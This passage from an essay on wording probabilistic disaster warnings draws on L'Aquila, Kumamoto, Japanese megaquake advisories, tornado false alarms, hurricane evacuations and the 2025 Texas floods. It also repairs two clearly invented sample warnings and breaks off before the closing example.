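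Two more tremors shook the city late on 5 April. At 3:32 the next morning an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. Relatives later testified that their families had always gone outside after a tremor, and that this time some had stayed in bed because of what officials had said. The testimony is believable, but it came from bereaved people who knew the outcome, and it can't show how many of the dead would otherwise have been outdoors.

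In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors had argued that the seven assessed the risk superficially and gave people false reassurance, though much of the foreign press described the case as a trial for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

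Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *Are short-term evacuations warranted?*, combined the changing earthquake probabilities before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake with estimates of casualties and costs, and concluded that evacuation is rarely worth its cost in such a crisis. A rough version of the cost-loss rule shows why. In the days before the earthquake, seismologists estimated the chance of a large one at about 0.1%. The earthquake killed about 1 in 230 of the city's roughly 70,000 people, so the risk to an average resident was about 4 in a million. If a government would spend €3 million to save one life, it should spend at most about €13 per person on precautions, which is less than the price of a night in a hotel.

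But someone in a weak old house might have faced ten times the average risk, and sleeping in the car or at a cousin's took little effort. Van Stiphout and colleagues so recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings and the poorest ground. Officials were therefore right not to empty the city, but the reassurance still did harm if it talked people out of an easy precaution that some were already taking.

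### Kumamoto, 2016

On 14 April 2016 a magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck Kumamoto, on Japan's southern island of Kyushu, and a magnitude 7.3 earthquake followed 28 hours later. More than 270 people died, most of them afterwards, from illness and the strain of living as evacuees. The larger earthquake broke the Futagawa segment of a known fault zone. The Earthquake Research Committee's *Evaluation of Earthquake in Kumamoto Region, Kumamoto Prefecture on April 16, 2016* (2016) reports that the committee had put the chance of an earthquake there at 0% to 0.9% over 30 years and labelled this "rather high".

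The label made sense to seismologists because most active faults on land go thousands of years between large earthquakes, so 0.9% is high for one. Residents might also have come across other figures. The national geological survey's fault database listed 6% for the same fault, according to Azuma's *A review of the probabilistic hazard assessment of Futagawa fault*. In 2013 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion had published much higher figures for whole regions.

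| Event within 30 years | Published chance |
|---|---|
| Earthquake on the Futagawa segment (the committee) | almost 0 to 0.9% |
| Earthquake on the Futagawa segment (the geological survey) | 6% |
| Magnitude 6.8 or more on an active fault in central Kyushu | 18–27% |
| Magnitude 6.8 or more on an active fault anywhere in Kyushu | 30–42% |

After the earthquake, members of parliament and journalists complained that people had read the 0.9% like a chance of rain and taken it as reassurance. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion repeated the complaint when it proposed changing the notation. Its own survey of 2,000 people across Japan, done shortly before the earthquake, gives the complaint little support. Respondents looked at the official fault probabilities and chose their reactions from a list. Only 4.3% said the figures for faults on land were so low that there was little need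 to worry, while 30% said they couldn't tell how accurate the figures were and 27% said that 30 years or more was too long to mean anything to them.

A simpler problem is that about 72% of respondents to the same survey had never seen the long-term forecasts before, so the forecasts could not have reassured them. Even among those who believed they lived near a high-probability fault, 61% had never seen the forecasts. In Kyushu and Okinawa, 39% did not know whether there was an active fault near them. Naoshi Hirata, a seismologist who now chairs the Earthquake Research Committee, wrote in 2017 that some people had believed that Kyushu did not have large earthquakes. Pupils at a Kumamoto high school recalled much the same in a survey by the school's earth science club, although they were answering after the event.

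### The forecast between the two earthquakes

The evidence is better for the forecast that the Japan Meteorological Agency issued on the afternoon of 15 April, between the two earthquakes. The forecast gave a 20% chance, over three days, of an aftershock with shaking of "lower 6" or more on the Japanese scale, and a 40% chance of "upper 5" or more. The magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck less than ten hours into that period.

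Seven months later, researchers posted questionnaires to 7,000 randomly chosen adults in the worst-hit places, and 3,274 sent back usable answers. *A Study on the 2016 Kumamoto Earthquake* (Kimura, Ohtomo and Hirata, 2017) analyses the survey, and the science ministry's *平成28年熊本地震における余震情報と避難行動等に係る影響等の把握等に関するアンケート調査及び分析報告書* (2017) has detailed tables. The table gives answers from the 2,520 people who lived outside Kumamoto city. Those in the city answered similarly.

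| What people recalled thinking | After the forecast of 15 April | After new information on 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| No more large aftershocks will come | 29.5% | 4.8% |
| Nobody can tell when aftershocks will come | 28.2% | 42.1% |
| A large aftershock may come | 17.5% | 23.0% |
| An even larger earthquake may come | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| 20% chance of "lower 6", 40% of "upper 5", within three days | 1.5% | 1.1% |

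Hardly anyone remembered the numbers, and nearly a third remembered the opposite of what the forecast implied. Some of this may be faulty memory, because the second earthquake was so much worse that people may exaggerate how little they had expected it. The change after 20 April is also weak evidence about wording, since by then everyone had lived through two disasters in a week.

People reacted to what they could see and feel. Half of those outside the city left their homes after the first earthquake and three-quarters after the second. Most of them went to their cars, and about 80% gave fear of aftershocks as a reason. Of those who stayed after the first earthquake, 53% said their house was undamaged, but that was a poor guide to whether it would survive a stronger one. After hearing the forecast, 42% stayed at home and 33% sheltered in a car.

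The word "aftershock" was part of the problem because it suggests that the worst is over. The committee dropped it from such forecasts later in 2016 and began advising people to expect shaking of similar strength for about a week.

### Letter ranks and the earthquake of July 2026

The committee also replaced the fault probabilities in its main presentation with letters. S means a 3% or greater chance of an earthquake within 30 years. A, which the Futagawa segment would have received, means 0.1% to 3%. Z means less than 0.1%, and X means unknown. An asterisk marks a fault that has already gone at least 70% of its average interval without an earthquake.

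At the end of 2016, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion surveyed another 2,000 people about the ranks. About 23% said the ranks made the risk easier to picture, and only 7% preferred the old numbers. But another 23% wanted the numbers printed as well, 23% did not understand what the ranks meant, and 24% still didn't know what to do. Ranks also remove information, since a fault at 3% and one at 15% are both ranked S.

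When the survey asked what the fault forecasts had led or would lead people to do, 32% chose securing their furniture and 12% chose strengthening their house. Matsumoto University's *熊本地震10年を前に地震災害に関するアンケート調査を実施* (2026) asked 2,000 residents of Nagano, a prefecture with many active faults, what they had already done. Fewer than 20% had secured their furniture. Among people in wooden houses built to the weaker pre-1981 standards, 11.6% had strengthened them, although more than 70% of those in unstrengthened wooden houses were worried about them. The two surveys covered different people, so the gap between their results is only suggestive, but a lack of worry was evidently not what kept people in Nagano from preparing.

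On 28 July 2026 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Kumamoto again, and shaking reached 7, the top of the Japanese scale. At least 30 people had died by 30 July, according to the Hong Kong news outlet 星島頭條's *熊本地震︱專家揭「S級」警戒或再有7.3級強震 福岡成另一高風險區域* (2026). The Earthquake Research Committee's *Evaluation of the 2026 Kumamoto Earthquake* (2026) attributes the earthquake to two neighbouring segments of the Hinagu fault zone. One of them, the Hinagu segment, was rated S*, with an almost 0 to 6% chance of an earthquake within 30 years.

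Information about this risk was publicly available beforehand. Experts had said repeatedly that the 2016 earthquakes left the southern part of the fault zone almost unbroken, according to The Straits Times' *Unruptured fault from 2016 likely behind powerful Japan temblor* (2026). A report by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had named Uki and Yatsushiro as the cities that an earthquake on the Hinagu segment could shake hardest, and in July 2026 instruments in Uki recorded some of the strongest shaking. But one earthquake is a weak test of the probability ranks. The society noted that the segment was in the top quarter of Japan's known active faults by probability, and an earthquake on a fault picked at random would fall in that quarter about one time in four.

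The other segment, Takano–Shirahata, was rated X, for unknown. The Earthquake Research Committee (2016) had described its probability as uncertain the day after the segment caused the first Kumamoto earthquake, and part of it broke again in 2026. A reader could mistake X for a low rank, since it comes after S and A in the official list and the proposal gave both X and Z a dash, while the other ranks had "high" or "rather high".

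The official wording after the 2026 earthquake reflected the lessons of 2016. The Earthquake Research Committee pointed out that earthquakes of similar size had followed one another in this region before, and advised caution for about a week, especially for the first two or three days. It gave no probability. Hirata asked people to watch for shaking of a similar strength. The Korean news site iNews24 quoted him correctly, but its headline, 설's *2~3일 내 더 큰 지진 올 듯* (2026), means roughly "bigger quake looks likely within two to three days". The largest earthquake in the next two weeks was a magnitude 6.1, which had struck 41 minutes after the first.

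### Japan's week-long advisories

Japan issued its first advisory about a possible Nankai Trough megaquake after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Miyazaki, in Kyushu, on 8 August 2024. The Japan Meteorological Agency said that a huge earthquake was more likely than usual but would not necessarily come. It based this on 1,437 past earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more worldwide. Six of them, or about 1 in 240, were followed within a week by one of about magnitude 8 or more nearby. The government asked people to check their supplies and escape routes and otherwise carry on as normal.

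Many organisations did more than that. The prime minister, Fumio Kishida, cancelled a trip to Central Asia, and the railway company slowed its bullet trains along part of the coast. The seaside town of Shirahama closed its beaches for a week at the height of the summer holidays and estimated its losses at around 500 million yen, mostly from cancelled bookings. Some shops rationed bottled water. These are observed actions by companies, officials and tourists, and they don't show how many households fixed bookcases to the wall.

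Whether Shirahama overreacted depends on what the closure might have prevented. At a chance of 1 in 240, a precaution that costs 500 million yen is worthwhile if it would prevent at least 120 billion yen of losses in a megaquake. Closing crowded beaches that a tsunami could reach in minutes might meet that threshold, particularly if bathers could not get uphill in time. The town had one evening to decide, with an advisory to be careful but carry on. In 2025 the government revised its guidelines to explain more clearly which activities could continue.

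A claim with no scientific basis may have deterred more travellers. A Japanese comic-book artist predicted a great disaster in July 2025, and the story spread widely in Hong Kong. Visitors from Hong Kong to Japan fell by about a third that June and July compared with a year earlier, according to Japan's tourism statistics, and airlines cut flights. The predicted disaster did not happen. The visitor counts are reliable, but other causes may have contributed to the fall. The comic named a specific month, which travellers can act on more easily than a warning that the risk is "higher than usual".

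The first advisory for the northern Pacific coast came on 9 December 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori, and the second followed the Sanriku earthquake in April 2026. No megaquake followed either advisory. If the chance is 1% each time, that should be the outcome for about 98% of such pairs. On 25 June 2026 a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck off Iwate, on the same coast, just below the magnitude 7 required for the special advisory. The agency still warned of strong shaking for a week, especially in the first two days, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. A resident of Iwate could therefore have been asked twice within about two months to be cautious for a week, first because of a possible megaquake and then because of ordinary aftershocks.

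A message that the risk has not risen is just as hard to word. After an earthquake injured 24 people in and around Aichi, in central Japan, on 8 November 2026, an expert panel found no sign that a Nankai megaquake had become more likely. Hirata, who chairs that panel too, announced that the earthquake "will not lead to a Nankai Trough megaquake", in News On Japan's translation. Taken literally, this means the earthquake had zero probability of leading to a megaquake, which the panel's evidence could not support. Unlike the official in L'Aquila, Hirata immediately added that a megaquake could still happen and that people should prepare.

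### Do false alarms make people ignore tornado warnings?

In the salting game, students followed advice less when it produced many false alarms or missed too many freezing nights. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) looked for the effect of false alarms in real casualties. They compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false alarm ratios, allowing for factors such as the tornado's strength, the time of day and the kind of housing. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

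Deaths are a better measure than stated intentions, but they are only indirect evidence of behaviour, because the data do not show whether any individual ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways the statistics did not capture, such as how many people have a basement or live out of earshot of a siren.

Surveys of residents give mixed results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to say they had protected themselves during real warnings, which agrees with Simmons and Sutter. But a county's actual ratio did not predict what people believed the ratio to be. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states and also found no link between the actual and perceived ratios. Unlike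 the earlier study, however, they found that the actual ratio did not predict protective action. People thought that warnings were more accurate than they are, and those who perceived more false alarms were more likely to say that they took shelter.

It is unclear how the local false-alarm ratio could change what people do if they don't know it. They might pick it up indirectly, for example from neighbours or broadcasters who have stopped taking warnings seriously. Or people who follow every warning closely might both notice more false alarms and take shelter more often, which would explain the odd result in the south-east. The evidence is also harder to interpret because, as Trainor and colleagues found, people disagree about what a false alarm is. If a tornado misses someone's street but hits the next town, that person may or may not call the warning a false alarm.

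Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who considered warnings inaccurate, because of either false alarms or missed tornadoes, trusted the weather service less and were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. The study measured intended behaviour, not responses to real warnings. A forecaster who issues fewer warnings to protect the service's reputation may damage it by missing a tornado. Simmons and Sutter estimated that reducing false alarms had about as much benefit as lengthening lead times, so achieving one at the expense of the other would not save lives.

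A tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011. The weather service had issued a warning about 17 minutes before the tornado touched down. A team from the service later interviewed about 100 people, most of whom recalled that they had not taken shelter at the first warning. They had looked outside, turned on the television or waited for a second siren. Many said that sirens went off so often in Joplin that one siren meant little to them.

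### Who leaves before a hurricane

People have days to decide whether to leave before a hurricane, and researchers have questioned residents after dozens of them. *Hurricane Evacuation Behavior* (Baker, 1991) reviewed surveys that followed twelve hurricanes between 1961 and 1989. The area's exposure and local officials' actions had the most influence on whether people left. People were much more likely to leave if they believed officials had ordered them to, and officials who went door to door got more people to leave than those who relied on the media.

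Huang, Lindell and Prater (2016) reached similar conclusions in *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, which combined 38 studies of real hurricanes with 11 of hypothetical ones. People were consistently more likely to leave if they received an official warning, lived in a mobile home or expected serious harm to themselves. Age, income and other personal characteristics had weaker effects. The factors had similar effects in the real and hypothetical studies, which gives some support to using experiments to study why people leave, but does not show that as many people leave as say they will.

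One unnecessary evacuation seems to do little to discourage people from evacuating again. In 1996 Hurricanes Bertha and Fran threatened the Carolinas within two months of each other. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, asked coastal residents about both and found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on what they did before Fran. When a hurricane turns away, people can see on a satellite picture why officials were worried, but they have no such picture after a false tornado warning.

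*Political storms* (Long, Chen and Rohla, 2020) used location data from millions of phones, rather than people's memories, to see who left home before hurricanes in Texas and Florida. Shortly before Hurricane Irma struck Florida in September 2017, some conservative commentators suggested that the media were exaggerating the threat from hurricanes. About 34% of likely Trump voters left home, compared with 45% of likely Clinton voters, and the gap remained when the researchers compared people in the same neighbourhoods. There had been little or no gap before earlier hurricanes. Everyone had the same forecast, so better wording from the forecasters might not have closed the gap.

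Strong wording is risky too. Before Hurricane Ike reached Galveston Bay in Texas in September 2008, the local forecast office wrote that people who stayed in small houses near the shore would face "certain death". Morss and Hayden interviewed residents some weeks later and found mixed opinions of the phrase, which they reported in *Storm Surge and "Certain Death"* (2010). Thousands of people stayed on Galveston Island and survived. The phrase applied to a narrower strip of shoreline, but few of those who stayed are likely to remember that when the next storm comes.

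### The Texas floods of July 2025

Before dawn on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River in the hills of central Texas rose about 26 feet in 45 minutes, according to state officials. The floods killed more than 130 people across the region, most of them in Kerr County. The dead included 27 girls and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a summer camp beside the river. Official logs and later testimony document the warnings almost hour by hour.

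| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 July, 1:18 p.m. | The National Weather Service issues a flood watch for the area, expecting 1 to 3 inches of rain and 5 to 7 in a few places |
| 4 July, 1:14 a.m. | It issues a flash flood warning for Kerr County, which sets off alerts on mobile phones |
| 4:03 a.m. | It declares a flash flood emergency, its highest level |
| 4:22 a.m. | A firefighter asks the county's dispatchers to send residents a phone alert, and the dispatcher says that a supervisor must approve it |

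The rainfall forecast was too low, since more than 10 inches fell in some places within a few hours. Forecasters cannot predict half a day ahead which valley a cluster of thunderstorms will stall over, but the watch was right about the kind of danger over a wide area. According to the weather service, its warning came more than three hours before the flooding became severe, which is a very long lead time for a flash flood.

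The clearest failure was in delivering the warnings. Most people along the river were asleep. Some had no phone signal or had silenced their phones, and the campers were not allowed phones. Kerr County had no flood sirens on the river, having failed to get money for a warning system years earlier, and its emergency coordinator was ill in bed. Some residents received the county's own alert about an hour after the firefighter's request, and others did not get it until mid-morning.

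Wording may also have played a part. The standard phone alert for flash floods describes a life-threatening situation and tells people not to travel unless they are fleeing an area subject to flooding. This is good advice for drivers, but a family in a riverside cabin needed an instruction to walk uphill at once. Such warnings are also common in those hills, and usually nothing worse than a flooded road follows. Some people slept through the alert, and nobody has shown that better wording would have saved them.

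The camp shows that people may be unable to act in time even when they receive a warning. The director's family said that he received the 1:14 alert, but he did not start moving the girls until more than an hour later. Some of the cabins stood on land marked as hazardous on official flood maps. Moving hundreds of children in the dark and rain takes a plan, whereas cabins on higher ground would not have needed evacuating. That September, Texas passed laws that require camps to have better emergency plans and keep cabins out of floodplains, and that help pay for sirens.

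Comfort, a small town downstream, had recently improved its sirens. Volunteer firefighters sounded them and drove around telling people to leave, and nobody in the town died. The sirens probably helped, but the water also reached Comfort hours after it hit places upriver, in daylight, when people had heard what had happened there.

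## Drafting a probabilistic warning

Agencies usually have to write warnings quickly, sometimes within an hour of an earthquake or in the middle of the night, so they settle much of the wording in advance.

### What the official guidance recommends

The 2008 guidelines on forecast uncertainty from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, advise forecasters to print a number beside a word with a fixed meaning and to compare the number with what is usual (Gill, Rubiera and colleagues, 2008). For example, a forecast could give a 60% chance of a storm this afternoon and note that this is about twice the normal chance for the time of year. The guidelines also suggest asking whether anyone could check the forecast afterwards. "A 30% chance of rain in the city" is too ambiguous to check. In an Australian survey the guidelines cite, 55% of people took it to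 mean rain anywhere in the city and 36% took it to mean rain everywhere.

On the WMO's scale, "very unlikely" means 1–9% and "unlikely" means 10–29%. The same document reprints the climate panel's scale with the figures for "very likely" and "virtually certain" swapped. Such errors are a good reason to put the number in the warning sentence itself.

Later WMO guidelines cover impact-based warnings, which describe the weather's effects as well as the weather itself. A driver learns more from "Fallen trees will probably block the coast road" than from "gusts of 70 mph". Cyrille Honoré, a WMO director, blamed unnecessary deaths on people not understanding the likely impacts, according to the Red Cross and Red Crescent's Climate Centre. But impacts are harder to verify than wind speeds, so these guidelines recommend building tools to monitor them.

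The USGS and GeoNet, New Zealand's geological hazard monitoring service, use templates for aftershock forecasts. The USGS forecast *July 6, 2019* (2019), issued about 45 minutes after the magnitude 7.1 earthquake in Southern California, opens with "Be ready for more earthquakes" and advice to drop, cover and hold on. It then gives the chance of a larger earthquake within a week (9%) and the likely number of aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more (250 to 3,600). It ends with the limits of the method and the date of the next update.

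The order is sensible, but the details are less so. The forecast gives times in Universal Time, which few Californians use, and schedules the next update for "on or before" a date a week away, although the risk falls fastest on the first day. It lists zero magnitude 3 earthquakes so far, presumably because software filled in the page before the earthquakes were added to the catalogue. Residents who had been feeling aftershocks for most of an hour had reason to doubt the other numbers.

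GeoNet describes scenarios. After the magnitude 7.8 Kaikōura earthquake of November 2016, GeoNet's *M7.8 Kaikoura Quake* (2017) gave three for the coming year:

| Scenario | Word | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Aftershocks die down, with none of magnitude 7 or more | Likely | 70% |
| An earthquake between magnitude 7.0 and 7.8 | Unlikely | 25% |
| An earthquake larger than 7.8 | Very unlikely | 5% |

GeoNet also said that earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more were about 30 times as frequent as normal, and gave a telephone number for people whose anxiety was disrupting their lives. The 2019 USGS forecast included neither a numerical comparison nor a helpline.

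A later forecast for central New Zealand described a 2% to 14% chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake within a year as "very unlikely". Risk Frontiers, a risk consultancy, thought such descriptions were too optimistic. On the WMO's scale, a 14% chance is "unlikely".

The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, which Italy appointed after L'Aquila, wrote principles instead of a template. Its final report (2011) recommended that an independent panel interpret the forecasts, that officials agree in advance which probabilities trigger which actions, and that the public receive probabilities continuously. The commission's chair, Jordan, added in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) that agencies should not introduce a new type of information during a crisis. According to Eos, Italy now produces a forecast every week, while New Zealand and the United States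 produce them for particular earthquake sequences.

All of these bodies want warnings to give the probability of a stated event in a stated period instead of a yes or no. They differ over whether to also describe the number in words, when to publish, and who should tell people what to do.

### An aftershock forecast, repaired

The first warning, including its place and figures, is invented. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck the Carrow Valley at 6 a.m. on Tuesday 10 March. At 6 p.m., seismologists estimated a 2% chance of a larger one within 7 days. An earthquake that large happens there about once a century, so the chance in an ordinary week is about 0.02%. The left column contains the draft, and the middle column contains the repaired warning, which reads continuously from top to bottom.

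| Invented draft | Repaired line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic advisory for the region. | Be ready for more earthquakes in the Carrow Valley this week. | It names the place and gives frightened readers the main point first |
| Aftershocks are likely to continue. | There is about a 1 in 3 chance (33%) of an aftershock of magnitude 5 or more by 6 p.m. on Tuesday 17 March. It could bring down walls that this morning's earthquake cracked. | The likeliest danger comes before the worst one, with its effect |
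| A larger event is unlikely (2%). | There is a small chance, about 2%, of an earthquake larger than this morning's magnitude 6.3 within the same 7 days. | "Event" is vague, and "unlikely" points readers towards nothing happening |
| (No comparison.) | We would expect one in about 200 of every 10,000 weeks like this, compared with 2 of every 10,000 ordinary weeks. | Few residents know the ordinary figure, and "100 times the usual" alone would sound like near-certainty |
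| It may occur at any time in the period. | About half of that 2% falls before 6 p.m. tomorrow. | Readers tend to expect the earthquake towards the end of the window |
| All estimates are subject to uncertainty. | The chance could be as low as 1% or as high as 4%, because we have only 12 hours of aftershocks to work from. | A range costs less trust than a vague caveat, and the cause explains why the figure may change |
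| The public should remain calm but vigilant. | Stay out of damaged buildings. If your house is unreinforced brick or stone, sleep somewhere safer tonight if you can. If the ground shakes, drop, cover and hold on. | People can do these things, and the precaution costs little for those most at risk |
| Further information will be issued in due course. | We will update this forecast at 8 a.m. tomorrow, or sooner if another earthquake of magnitude 5 or more strikes. | People know when to look again and need not rely on rumours |

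The 33% follows from the 2%. If b is 1, about 20 times as many earthquakes reach magnitude 5 as reach 6.3, so a 2% chance of an earthquake of at least 6.3 means an average of about 0.4 earthquakes of at least 5, and a 33% chance of one or more. The "half" comes from the illustrative ETAS values used earlier and counts only direct aftershocks.

Forecasters often list the largest possible earthquake first, so someone who reads only the first line learns about the least likely one. After the magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka in July 2025, a USGS summary began with the 2% chance of another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more, followed by 24% for magnitude 7 and 96% for magnitude 6.

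"Small chance" is the most debatable change. The term on both the WMO and GeoNet scales would be "very unlikely", and an agency that has used a scale for years has good reason to keep it, because people can mistake a change of wording for a change in risk. The number matters more than the phrase. The word "within" follows a recommendation in a review by Mizrahi and colleagues (2024), but there is little evidence for it, and the line about tomorrow evening probably helps more.

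### A hurricane that may strengthen, repaired

The second warning is also invented. At 5 a.m. on Wednesday 9 September, Hurricane Quill has winds of 85 mph and should come ashore near Port Ansley early on Friday. Its most likely strength at landfall is 100 mph, but there is a 25% chance of 130 mph or more (Category 4 or higher). A hurricane that strong hits this coast about once in 50 years, always within a 13-week season, so the chance of one in an ordinary week of the season is about 1 in 650.

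| Invented draft | Repaired line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quill should make landfall on Friday as a Category 2 hurricane with winds of 100 mph. | Prepare for a Category 4 hurricane between Port Ansley and Cape Dunmore early on Friday 11 September. | A single wind speed hides the outcome that people most need to prepare for |
| Rapid intensification cannot be ruled out. | There is a real chance, about 25%, that Quill will strengthen quickly and come ashore with winds of 130 mph or more. In an ordinary September week that chance is about 1 in 650. | "Cannot be ruled out" fits 1% as well as it fits 60% |
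| (No range.) | Winds of about 100 mph are most likely. There is an 80% chance that they will be between 75 and 145 mph, and a 10% chance that they will be stronger. Warm water could strengthen Quill, but dry air nearby could weaken it. | Readers often take the top of a range as the maximum |
| The cone shows the probable track. | The cone shows only where the centre may go. Dangerous wind and flooding will reach places outside it. In evacuation zone A, the sea could fill ground-floor rooms. | Many people read the cone as the size of the storm, and the impact shows why zone A must leave |
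| Residents should monitor the storm and complete preparations. | If you are in zone A, leave by noon on Thursday, even if Quill has not strengthened by then. Driving will become dangerous from about 5 p.m. | Waiting for proof could leave too little time |
| The next advisory will be at 11 a.m. | Our next forecast is at 11 a.m. today. It will use new wind measurements from an aircraft. | It tells people what might change the forecast |

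The WMO's scale would be dangerous here because it classifies a 25% chance of a Category 4 hurricane as "unlikely". The scale ignores severity, so it suits forecasts of showers better than warnings of disasters. "Real chance" has no official definition and could sound like an attempt to frighten people, so it should always appear with the 25% figure.

The comparison with an ordinary week is the least useful line in the message, and the first a broadcaster should cut, because everybody in Port Ansley already knows this week isn't ordinary. The comparison is, however, essential in the aftershock forecast.

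The line about the 10% chance of stronger winds is meant to prevent a mistake made in North Dakota in 1997. Months before the Red River flooded Grand Forks, forecasters gave the city two expected flood levels, and few people realised that the water could rise well above both. The flood was several feet higher than forecast, a normal error for a forecast of that kind, and did severe damage, according to the National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006). The city engineer said afterwards that, with proper notice, most of the city could have been protected.

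Emergency managers set the deadline for zone A, and they have to accept that most such evacuations will look unnecessary. Gill and colleagues describe an agency that evacuates at a 10% chance of destructive winds and should expect nine needless evacuations for every one that saves lives. At 25%, the ratio is three to one. Tornado warnings leave no time for this kind of decision. The National Research Council acknowledged that including uncertainty information in very short-notice warnings might delay people, but thought that a consistent indication of confidence could still help.

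### Choices that the evidence has not settled

Sara McBride, a social scientist at the USGS, gives two reasons for putting the recommended action before the probability. People who have just been through severe shaking do best with simple messages, and bad news is less effective without something useful to do about it (Seismological Society of America's *What Are the Ethics of Sharing Earthquake Aftershock Forecasts Globally?* (2024)). But an instruction without a probability leaves readers to trust the agency blindly, and a hospital manager needs the probability first. It seems right to put the action first in a phone alert and the probability first in a briefing to officials. This judgment rests on general research about people under stress, and a direct comparison of the two orders would be better evidence.

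Schneider, Wein and colleagues (2025), in *Meet the people where they are*, studied what people in El Salvador, Mexico and the United States needed from aftershock forecasts and found that needs varied more by profession than by country. This supports writing separate versions of a warning for engineers, journalists and householders, but the versions may disagree. In GeoNet's Kaikōura forecast, the table gave a 25% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more within a year, while the scenarios added up to 30%. GeoNet explained that the scenarios covered a wider area and used newer information, but readers had to find that explanation.

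A probabilistic warning can be written in tiers, with more detail in each, so that people can stop reading when they have what they need. *Communicating Aftershock Forecasts for Situational Awareness During Humanitarian Response* (van der Elst, McBride and colleagues, 2021) describes a forecast in this form. Every tier should use the same figures for the same area and period.

Agencies also disagree about very small probabilities. California adopted four alert levels in 1991 for a major earthquake on the southern San Andreas Fault within three days:

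| Level | Chance within 3 days | Record over the first 20 years or so |
|---|---|---|
| A | Above 25% | Never reached |
| B | 5–25% | Twice |
| C | 1–5% | About ten times |
| D | 0.1–1% | More common, with no formal alerts |

The chance of a large earthquake at L'Aquila was about 0.1%, at the bottom of level D, so a Californian protocol would not have triggered an alert. The commission's approach would have meant publishing a number every week.

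The argument against publishing such figures is that they can frighten people, harm tourism and teach the public to ignore forecasts. GeoNet acknowledges that some residents would rather not hear the probabilities, while others find them reassuring even without really understanding them (GeoNet's *Earthquake forecasts*). The argument for publishing is that withholding the figures leaves room for amateur predictions, as the radon predictions at L'Aquila showed. The argument for publishing them routinely is stronger, because without years of similar numbers for comparison, a 0.1% published during a crisis looks like an alarm.

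"Less than 1%" is a poor compromise because it covers both 0.9% and 0.001%, and people round it up. In 2020 the USGS forecast a less than 1% chance of a larger earthquake near Salt Lake City within a week, and HSToday's *Salt Lake City Earthquake* (2020) gave the chance as "1 Percent" in its headline. GeoNet's *Canterbury earthquake forecasts* (2025) puts the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake within a year at "<1%", although the expected number in the same table, 0.004, implies 0.4%. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend a format, tested on the public in several countries, that gives the percentage and asks readers to imagine 100,000 places with the same chance. For L'Aquila, the earthquake would have happened in about 100 of those places and not in the other 99,900.

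The last disagreement is over whether scientists should advise action or only state the risk. Jordan argues that scientists should only supply probabilities and leave officials to weigh the cost of precautions against the harm they might prevent. At L'Aquila, the two roles merged when officials and scientists let themselves be drawn into answering whether a larger earthquake would come, and the public heard their reassurance as an "anti-alarm", a promise that it would not. A scientist who recommends evacuation also has a reason to adjust the next probability to support that advice.

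Strict separation can be slow, however. In March 2009 a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck near the southern end of the San Andreas Fault. California's expert council met within three and a half hours and put the chance of a major earthquake over the next several days at 1% to 5%, compared with about 0.01% in an ordinary three-day period. The state took a day to pass this estimate to its field offices, and by then much of the extra risk had gone.

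Most of the advice the USGS and GeoNet give, such as dropping under a table, costs nothing and is right at any probability, so a scientist can repeat it without making anyone else's decision. But evacuations and school closures cost other people money, so officials should answer for them. If scientists and officials agree on thresholds beforehand, both can act quickly. *Estimating aftershock risk for entry into earthquake-damaged buildings* (Hardebeck and Poulos, 2026) provides a way to convert a USGS aftershock forecast into the chance of strong shaking, so that users can check whether the risk is within the limit they have set for going inside. In the Carrow Valley warning, the seismologists would sign the probabilities and the emergency office would sign the advice on where to sleep.

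### How to say "we do not know when"

"Nobody can predict earthquakes" is true, but during a run of small earthquakes it can sound like "nothing has changed". Government scientists said much the same in response to the radon predictions at L'Aquila. They also said, correctly, that a large earthquake remained improbable, but they didn't mention that the chance had risen, by Jordan's estimate perhaps a hundredfold. "A large earthquake could strike at any moment" is also misleading, because it is always true but people hear it as a warning of immediate danger.

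The solution is to state the ignorance, then what is known, then a precaution that works at any hour. For the Carrow Valley, an invented version might read:

> The chance of a larger earthquake this week is about 2%. It is highest tonight and falls each day unless another strong earthquake strikes. We cannot tell you whether or when a larger one will happen. Keep shoes and a torch by your bed.

The warning should give the number without a qualifier, because "only 2%" plays the risk down and "as much as 2%" plays it up. "Overdue" wrongly implies that earthquakes follow a timetable. "Falls each day" needs the condition after it, because a strong aftershock would raise the chance again. For a hazard with a constant yearly rate, the middle sentence should say that the event is as likely next year as in any other year.

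### Ending an alert when nothing happened

The first message should give its expiry date. The California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council's 2009 advisory partly did this by adding that "this potential will rapidly diminish over this time period". No larger earthquake followed. An end date is harder to choose for a swarm, a cluster of small earthquakes without a clear mainshock. *Aftershock and Foreshock Probabilities*, a presentation to the council, lists the duration of the increased activity among the major uncertainties. For a swarm, forecasters can instead set a date to review the alert.

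On Tuesday 17 March, the invented Carrow Valley alert could end like this:

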